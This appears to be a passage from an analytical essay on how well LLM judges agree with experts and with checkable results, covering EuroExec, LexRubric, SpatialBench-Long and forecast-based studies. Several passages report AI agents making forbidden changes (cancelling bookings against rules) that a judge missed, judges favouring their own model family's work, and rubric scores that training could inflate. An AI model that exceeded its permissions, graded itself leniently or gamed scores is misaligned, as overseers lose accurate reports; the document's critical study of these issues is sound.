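The judge also ranked the six models in the same overall order as the experts, but with larger gaps. Its rubric averages ranged from 2.72 to 4.54, while the experts' ranged from 3.04 to 4.14. Arnal and colleagues argue that the judge's high agreement is an artefact of this wider spread.

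This explanation can't be right for Kendall's tau, which uses only the order of the scores. If an expert scores three answers 3.0, 3.5 and 4.0, a judge that scores them 1, 3 and 5 has a tau of 1, and so does one that scores them 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3.

A wider spread might still matter by producing fewer ties. The common version of the statistic for rankings with ties is:

tau-b = (C − D) ÷ √[(C + D + T₁) × (C + D + T₂)]

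Here C is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, D is the number in opposite orders, and T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs tied only in the first and only in the second ranking. If a judge broke its ties at random, C and D would grow equally on average, so the numerator would stay the same, the denominator would grow, and tau-b would fall. Breaking ties raises agreement only if the judge mostly breaks them the way the experts do, which reflects real information about the experts' preferences.

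A better explanation is that the judge makes less random error than the experts. Suppose that for each pair of answers there is an order that most experts would choose, and that each expert independently chooses it with probability *p*. The expected tau between two experts is then (2*p* − 1)². The experts' tau of 0.34 with each other implies that each chooses the majority's order about 79% of the time. A scorer that always chose the majority's order would have a tau of √0.34, or 0.58, with each expert. The judge's tau of 0.47 with the experts corresponds to choosing the majority's order on about 90% of pairs.

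DeepSeek may not be reading the answers more carefully than the experts. Fable 5 usually beats Mistral Large, so a judge that recognised each model's style could rank the six models in the same order on every question and still agree well with the experts. Such a judge would also exaggerate the gaps between the models' averages, as DeepSeek does. Arnal and colleagues could test this by comparing the experts' rankings with one fixed order of the six models. If the fixed order agrees with the experts as well as DeepSeek does, DeepSeek's agreement is no evidence that it can assess individual answers.

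DeepSeek also gave all six models lower marks than the experts did on the checklist, by 0.9 points for Fable 5 and 10.6 for Mistral Large. It gave GPT-5.5 an average of 51.1%, slightly less than the experts gave Opus 4.8, whose Solve Rate was 17 points below GPT-5.5's. Using this judge instead of the experts could therefore change a model's Solve Rate a lot without changing which model ranks first.

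### Comparing the judge with the right people

Arnal and colleagues present their result as a replication of Huidrom and Belz (2025), *Ask Me Like I'm Human*, which used short texts that 17 systems had written from database facts. For correctness, the average score of three language models correlated at 0.97 with the average human score, compared with 0.69 for a single person. But the 0.97 was calculated from each system's average score, and averaging cancels most of the random error. The 0.69 probably comes from individual texts, because averaging a single person's scores over many texts would also have made them much less noisy. If so, the comparison is unfair to the people. EuroExec avoids this problem by comparing rankings within each question for both the judge and the experts.

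Another unfair comparison is to measure a judge's agreement with a panel's pooled marks but people's agreement with each other. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters for ratings of *commit messages*, the notes programmers write to describe changes to their code. Six people had rated how well each message explained the reason for a change. On the 200 messages they disagreed about most, GPT-4's agreement with their median mark was 0.63 (Krippendorff's alpha), while their agreement with one another was 0.40. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, the human figure rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was no longer statistically significant.

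Selecting only the disputed items can also make the judge look better than the human graders when it isn't, because those are the items on which these particular people happened to disagree. When He and colleagues replaced GPT-4 Turbo with a person as the judge of disputed summaries of computer code, that person seemed to beat the other two people by about as much as GPT-4 Turbo had.

EuroExec's main comparison avoids both problems because it compares one judge and one expert with the same kind of target and uses all the questions. But when He and colleagues made the same comparison on three software tasks, people agreed with one another more than the judge agreed with them on all three, although the difference on one task could be due to chance. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did not consistently do better. So a judge agrees with experts more than another expert does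 on some tasks but not on others.

A judge's agreement with people also depends on which people the evaluator asks. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately. Scores from one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the others', so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. Their ratings depended partly on the news article but hardly at all on which system had summarised it.

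A reliable panel can therefore still be a poor choice for comparing systems. Differences between the summarising systems explained 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings, 26.5% in the experts' and 39.5% in the judge's. The judge separated the systems more sharply than the experts did, as in EuroExec. Narayanan's experts had seen one another's first ratings before giving their final ones, so they agreed more than independent experts would have.

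Sovrano AI chose the specialists for EuroExec by CV and interview and paid them with reference to early-career salaries. Members of a supervisory board might want different things from a memo than these specialists do, so an evaluator who plans to use a judge for board papers should check its grades against those of people who read such papers.

Low agreement among experts can also make a judge look worse than it is. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three human annotators and three model judges assessed legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On comprehensiveness, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the annotators. Each judge's correlation with the average human score was between 0.16 and 0.33, and the study concludes that the judges follow a pattern of their own rather than human judgment.

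An alpha of 0.09 implies a reliability of about 0.23 for the average of three annotators' marks. Even a perfect scorer would reach a correlation of only about 0.48 with that average, so comparing a judge with these marks can't meaningfully test it. The annotators' marks on the five-point criteria were within one point of each other around 90% of the time, so the low alpha may mean that the answers were too similar to rank.

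### Lawyers marking with the judge's rubric

Experts agree more closely with a judge when both use the same detailed criteria. For *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), lawyers and doctoral students in law wrote 12,337 criteria for 649 questions about Chinese law. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and the judge, Qwen3.6-27B, checks the criteria one at a time. Three legal experts then used the same criteria to mark six models' answers to 50 of the questions.

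In LexRubric, the judge and an expert gave the same verdict on 79.4% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.59. When the verdicts were combined into a ranking of the six models, the average tau-b between the judge and an expert was 0.80. The 0.47 to 0.51 in EuroExec is not directly comparable, because it is based on rankings within each question, whereas the LexRubric figure uses rankings over 50 questions. Over all its questions together, EuroExec's judge ranked the six models in the same order as the experts.

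The LexRubric result is reasonable evidence that the judge applies the criteria as lawyers would, but not that the criteria are the right ones. In one example, a repair shop, a lender with a registered mortgage and a second creditor all have claims on the same car. The model correctly explained who gets paid first and why, and earned 26 points. It earned no points on three criteria that require citing particular articles of the Civil Code.

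The missing article numbers make the answer worse in a court document, but the owner of the car may only need to know the order of payment.

Chen and colleagues checked the rubrics without human marks by having three Qwen3 models of very different sizes answer the questions. They flagged a rubric if a smaller model outscored a larger one or if the scores were too similar. An AI system suggested repairs, experts reviewed them, and the researchers dropped questions that still failed to separate the models.

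LexRubric kept questions on which larger Qwen models did better. Like Tkachenko and colleagues' method for finding stricter criteria, this assumes that the stronger model's answer is better, so it selects for whatever larger Qwen models do well, which may include citing more laws. EuroExec rewrote questions until a model did badly. In both cases, the scores partly reflect how the researchers chose the questions.

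Three other judges, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5, ranked LexRubric's 18 models almost exactly as Qwen did, which makes favouritism by the Qwen judge less likely. But the models' scores ranged from 6% to 75% of the available points, so most pairs were easy to rank.

### Interpretations that go beyond the words

A rubric can also penalise what makes an analysis useful. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studies a common task in qualitative research, working out what people mean in an interview. Five models wrote one-sentence interpretations of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the sentences with ready-made criteria from Amazon's evaluation service, and people rated 60 of them for accuracy, nuance and coherence.

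The judge and the people ranked the five models somewhat similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.60, but with so few models this could easily be chance (p = 0.28). The human averages are also rough, since each rests on 12 sentences about different excerpts. Han and colleagues recommend using a judge to eliminate weak models, because the judge and the people put the same two models at the bottom. But two random rankings would share their bottom two one time in ten, and one of the two models here, Gemini 2.5 Pro, often stopped mid-sentence.

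The judge gave 59 of the 60 sentences the top mark for coherence. Across all the excerpts, two models averaged exactly 5 for coherence, and two others averaged 4.997 and 4.994. Coherence still seemed the most useful of the judge's criteria for comparing models, because it had a rank correlation of 0.63 with human ratings of accuracy. But a rank correlation treats a gap of 0.003 as a full step in the ranking, so it can make a nearly constant score look informative.

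Two examples help show how the judge went wrong. An interviewer exclaimed "oh my god, that's a lot", and a model wrote that the interviewer was astonished. People gave this interpretation 4.89 out of 5, but the judge gave it 2 for faithfulness because the interviewer had not explicitly stated any astonishment. In another excerpt, someone said little more than "for math teacher", and a model wrote that the speaker was describing extensive experience as an educator. People gave this interpretation 2.22, but the judge gave it 5.

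Han and colleagues chose these cases because the disagreement was greatest, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often it happens. The second looks like simply a mistake, since the speaker hadn't mentioned extensive experience. The criterion at least partly explains the first. Amazon defines faithfulness as staying grounded in the source and avoiding unsupported information, but the models were told to express what the speaker meant without repeating the words. A judge that treats "unsupported" as "unstated" will mark down even obvious inferences.

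Much of the advice in EuroExec is also inference, such as what a debt covenant means for the choice between three expansion plans. The criterion for such work should be whether the evidence supports a conclusion, not whether the source already contains it. Researchers could then test the judge on pairs of interpretations that both go beyond the source, where the context supports only one.

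## Rubric scores compared with checkable results in biological data analysis

Experts and judges read the same text, so a well-written wrong answer can mislead both. If a problem has a known result, the answer can be checked against it regardless of how well it reads. In *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology*, Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 24 such problems and had four judges score the record of the work. The judges largely agreed with one another, but their scores were only modestly related to whether the agents reached the right result.

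### A cancer question with a known answer

SpatialBench-Long is a benchmark from the company LatchBio. Its data show which genes are active at each place in a tissue. An *agent* here is a language model that can open files and run programs. It receives the raw data, a description of the experiment and a question, and chooses its own methods.

One question is about lung cancer in mice. The cancer cells collect small changes in their DNA and pass them on when they divide, so cells with similar changes are closely related. The agent must find the parts of the original tumour that are most closely related to the *metastases*, the tumours that have spread elsewhere. It must then say which gene programs (sets of genes that work together, for example in response to low oxygen) are unusually active or inactive in those parts.

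The endpoint check is code that grades only the final answer, which the agent builds from a fixed vocabulary. The accepted answer has five kinds of biological program that are more active and two that are less active. Blood-vessel growth sounds plausible but isn't accepted. An agent passes only if its answer meets every requirement.

The rubric covers the steps where an analysis is likely to go wrong. Here the agent should combine the gene and DNA-change data, outline the tumours sensibly, and use the DNA changes to match metastases to their origin. It should then mark a connected region and look for programs found in several tumour layers. An agent that completes the first four steps but examines only one layer can earn much of the rubric score and still fail.

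### Judges that agree with one another

The judges were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. They scored 792 runs, in which 11 models tried each problem three times. The correlation between pairs of judges' scores averaged 0.93, and all four judges ranked the models in broadly the same order.

Only 47 of the runs passed the endpoint check. Passing runs averaged 72.2% on the rubric, compared with 45.8% for failing runs. The correlation between a run's mean rubric score and whether it passed was 0.24.

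Diks and colleagues also compared the rubric scores with a less sparse endpoint signal. Across 692 runs, the two had a Pearson correlation of 0.36 and a Spearman (rank) correlation of 0.34. The Pearson figure is uncertain because there were only 24 problems, and its 95% interval runs from 0.07 to 0.57. Differences in difficulty between problems don't explain the relationship, because the correlation was still 0.34 among runs on the same problem.

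They describe this signal as the share of a model's attempts at a problem that passed. By that definition, at most 81 runs could have a value above zero, because the 11 models passed at least once in only 27 combinations of model and problem, with three runs in each. But they report a value above zero for 275 runs, so the signal probably includes partial credit for partly correct answers.

### The model with eight passes and an average rubric score

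Gemini 3.5 Flash passed as often as any other model, but its mean rubric score was only 46.5%:

| Model | Passes in 72 runs | Mean rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | about 63% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | about 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | about 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | about 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | about 56% |

Diks and colleagues take this as a sign that either the rubrics or the official answers are brittle. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the difference between eight and four passes in 72 runs could easily be due to chance. Gemini's rubric score is also close to the average for all runs, about 47%, and mostly reflects the 64 runs that failed. If Gemini's eight passing runs scored 72%, like the average passing run, its failing runs averaged about 43%. The same assumption gives about 62% for GPT-5.5's failing runs. The main open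 question is therefore why the judges scored GPT-5.5's failing runs so much higher.

### How rare passes lower a correlation

A correlation with pass or fail is low when nearly every run fails, even if the rubric separates the two groups well. In this invented example, failing runs score 40 or 60 and passing runs score 60 or 80. Only the number of passes changes:

| Rubric score | Half pass: passes | Half pass: fails | Few pass: passes | Few pass: fails |
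|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 19 |
| 60 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 19 |
| 80 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Correlation** | **0.71** | | **0.40** | |

In the second set, almost all the variation in rubric scores is among runs that failed, and a pass-or-fail result can't explain any of it. The general formula is:

correlation = gap between the group averages × √[*p*(1 − *p*)] ÷ standard deviation of all scores

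Here *p* is the share of runs that pass. If half of the runs had passed, with the same gap and spread as in the biology data, the correlation would rise from 0.24 to about 0.46. The small number of passes therefore explains a good part of the low correlation, but even with an even split the correlation would be far from perfect.

The *area under the curve* (AUC) avoids this problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen passing run has a higher rubric score than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counted as half. The AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.50 for guessing. On *scBench-Long*, a similar benchmark that uses single-cell data, 11.7% of runs passed (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The correlation there was a little higher, at 0.29, and the AUC was almost the same, at 0.77.

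Because passes are rare, a run with a high rubric score can still be more likely to fail than to pass. In SpatialBench-Long, the top tenth of runs by rubric score contained more than half of the passes, but about two-thirds of the runs in that group failed.

### Whether the rubric rewards style

Models' rubric scores still differed after Diks and colleagues adjusted for the problem, the endpoint score and whether the run passed. One model scored 26.8 points lower than expected and another 11.6 points higher. The judges may have given some models higher scores because of how those models present their work.

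All four judges come from Anthropic or OpenAI and were also among the models they scored. Those two companies' models received the highest scores. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that judges can favour their own work even when a program can verify every criterion. When code had failed a test, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own code about 20 times as often as code by unrelated models, though the ratios for the other judges in that study were between 0.8 and 6. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, judges favoured their own answers by 1.22 ranking places with a rubric and 1.26 without one.

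A judge may give its own model family high scores because that family's work is better, so high scores alone don't prove bias. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares how different judges rate the same model. Qwen at first seemed to favour its own family by 16 percentage points, while Yi seemed to show no such preference. Under this comparison, both favoured their own families by 7.6 points.

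The Anthropic and OpenAI judges in SpatialBench-Long ranked the models alike, so bias toward their own company's models probably isn't the main cause. But this agreement can't rule out a bias that both judges share. Adding a Gemini judge would help test for one, as would rewriting every record in the same plain style, without changing its steps or results, and scoring it again.

### Whether the endpoint is too strict

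A sound analysis can fail the endpoint check. Diks and colleagues read 75 runs and found that some partly correct answers had lost credit because they used a different name for a correct item or omitted a correct item.

LatchBio also found problems in SpatialBench, an earlier benchmark of shorter tasks. In LatchBio's *Human Verification of SpatialBench*, experts given only the instructions and data reproduced an accepted answer for 115 of 159 tasks over two rounds. In one task, an expert correctly concluded that two genes are active together in bone, but calculated a correlation of 0.85 where the answer key had 0.62. Some other failures came from experts rushing, so the 44 tasks whose answers weren't reproduced are not necessarily all flawed. SpatialBench-Long grades conclusions instead of exact numbers, which should avoid some of these problems.

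A strict endpoint could explain why GPT-5.5's good work often failed, but not why Gemini passed just as often with lower rubric scores. For that, the endpoint would have to accept some weak analyses. *BiomniBench*, which scores the whole record of biomedical analyses, warns that an agent can reach a correct answer from memory or by chance. Reading Gemini's eight passing runs would show whether it was lucky or used a valid method that the rubric didn't recognise.

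### Whether the two scores measure different things

An agent gets rubric credit for each correct step, but it passes the endpoint check only if every step is correct. Suppose an analysis has five steps, and an agent gets each one right 60% of the time, independently. Its average rubric score is 60%, but it gets all five right only 8% of the time (0.6⁵). An agent can therefore get a respectable rubric score and rarely pass, even if both measures are accurate.

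The 75 runs that the researchers read fit this explanation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models most often failed at the final decision, after doing much of the analysis well. Gemini more often failed by comparing the wrong groups or mishandling the data. However, the researchers chose the runs partly for their unusual rubric scores, so the sample can't show how common each kind of failure is.

*GeneBench-Pro*, a test of genetic data analysis, describes a similar gap. Models often notice a warning sign in the data but don't change their method. A rubric that gives points for noticing would still reward them. But in *APeB* (2026), a benchmark for personalised AI agents, the models that did better on the task also scored higher on the rubric.

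The evidence best supports the view that the rubric measures partial progress, and that its link to the endpoint looks weaker than it is because passes are rare. Style or favouritism may add to the differences in scores between models. To find out how much, experts would need to assess the records without knowing which model did the work or what scores the judges gave it.

### What a checkable result adds to expert marks

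In the study of advice to executives, disagreement among the experts limited how well anyone could test the judge. Checking an answer against a fixed endpoint gives the same result every time, and fluent writing can't influence it. Experts still have to establish the right answer, but they do so before they see the agent's work.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested a judge on conversations in which agents handled simulated requests to an airline and a shop. The judge repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with a check of the final database on only 56.2% of cases. People confirmed 11 cases in which the agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a booking against the rules. The judge passed at least ten of them. A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether a change should have happened with whether one did.

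An outside check matters even more if developers train on the scores, because training can raise a rubric score without improving the answers. Rubric scores are still attractive for training because 94% of the biology runs earned some points, while only 6% passed.

Most analytical questions don't have a checkable result. A city that makes its buses free can't observe what would have happened if it had kept fares. Good advice can turn out badly through bad luck, and whether lighter traffic is worth the cost depends partly on what people value. An interview or a historical document may support more than one interpretation. Even in biology, Diks and colleagues discarded many candidate questions because their reanalysis of the data didn't support the published claim. Their results therefore come from questions with unusually settled answers.

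### Forecasts that later resolve

Some analyses include predictions that can later be checked against outcomes. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 55,463 forecasts about world events, each with a written explanation. GPT-4o scored every explanation for 60 patterns of reasoning, such as using statistics from past cases or oversimplifying. A statistical model combined these scores into a single score that predicted the accuracy of the forecasts.

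This score had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast and 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season. A single outcome depends heavily on luck. If an event has a 10% chance, one person might forecast 10% and another 60%, and the event might still happen. The usual penalty is the squared error, so the better forecaster would get 0.81 and the worse one 0.16. Over many such events, the better forecaster would have the lower average penalty, 0.09 compared with 0.34.

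The combined score worked almost as well on newer forecasts whose outcomes GPT-4o couldn't have seen in training, with correlations of 0.16 and 0.46. On a subset of the original forecasts, people's ratings of the explanations correlated at only 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with 0.23 for the combined score. The ratings correlated at 0.62 with explanation length, which was almost unrelated to accuracy.

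The score was much better at finding poor explanations than at separating good ones from excellent ones, which is the harder task when most answers are strong. Someone evaluating policy memos could ask for several dated forecasts in each, such as the number of bus trips next June. The forecasts would test whether the memo is right about the facts, but not whether its recommendation is wise.

### Planted errors

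Evaluators can also create a known answer by planting errors, as in the tests with damaged answers, but here the reviewer has to find them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, such as the deletion of a statement that the paper reported every measure.

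Litvak didn't count false alarms, and a system that criticises everything will find many errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) therefore includes a clean copy of each paper and plants errors at three levels of severity. The results also depend on the kind of error. In *ProReviewer* (2026), each of 115 papers had one error in a finding, result or conclusion, and the best system reported only 27% of these errors.

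Planting an error in the data tests the analysis more directly. In some SpatialBench-Long problems, researchers deliberately swapped the labels for adult and aged mice, and agents consistently missed the swap. A policy evaluation could do the same with two cities' traffic figures. Natural errors may be harder to find than planted ones, and an analysis without errors can still be shallow.

### Conclusions recomputed from data

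When a conclusion rests on data, another analyst can try to reproduce it. This can test the numerical parts of a business or policy report, even when the final recommendation has no right answer. Reproducing a conclusion takes skilled work, and the result can depend on choices the question leaves open.

One LatchBio task was to measure how strongly inflammation in two kinds of brain cell is linked in old and young mice, but it didn't specify how close two cells must be to count as neighbours. The answer key gave correlations of 0.32 for old mice and −0.17 for young ones, while an expert calculated 0.14 and 0.29. The expert still chose the interpretation in the key, that the link is associated with age, although the expert's figures show a weaker link in old mice. A check of the conclusion alone would have passed the expert's answer. A better check would repeat the calculation with several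 reasonable definitions of a neighbour and accept the conclusion only if most of the results support it.
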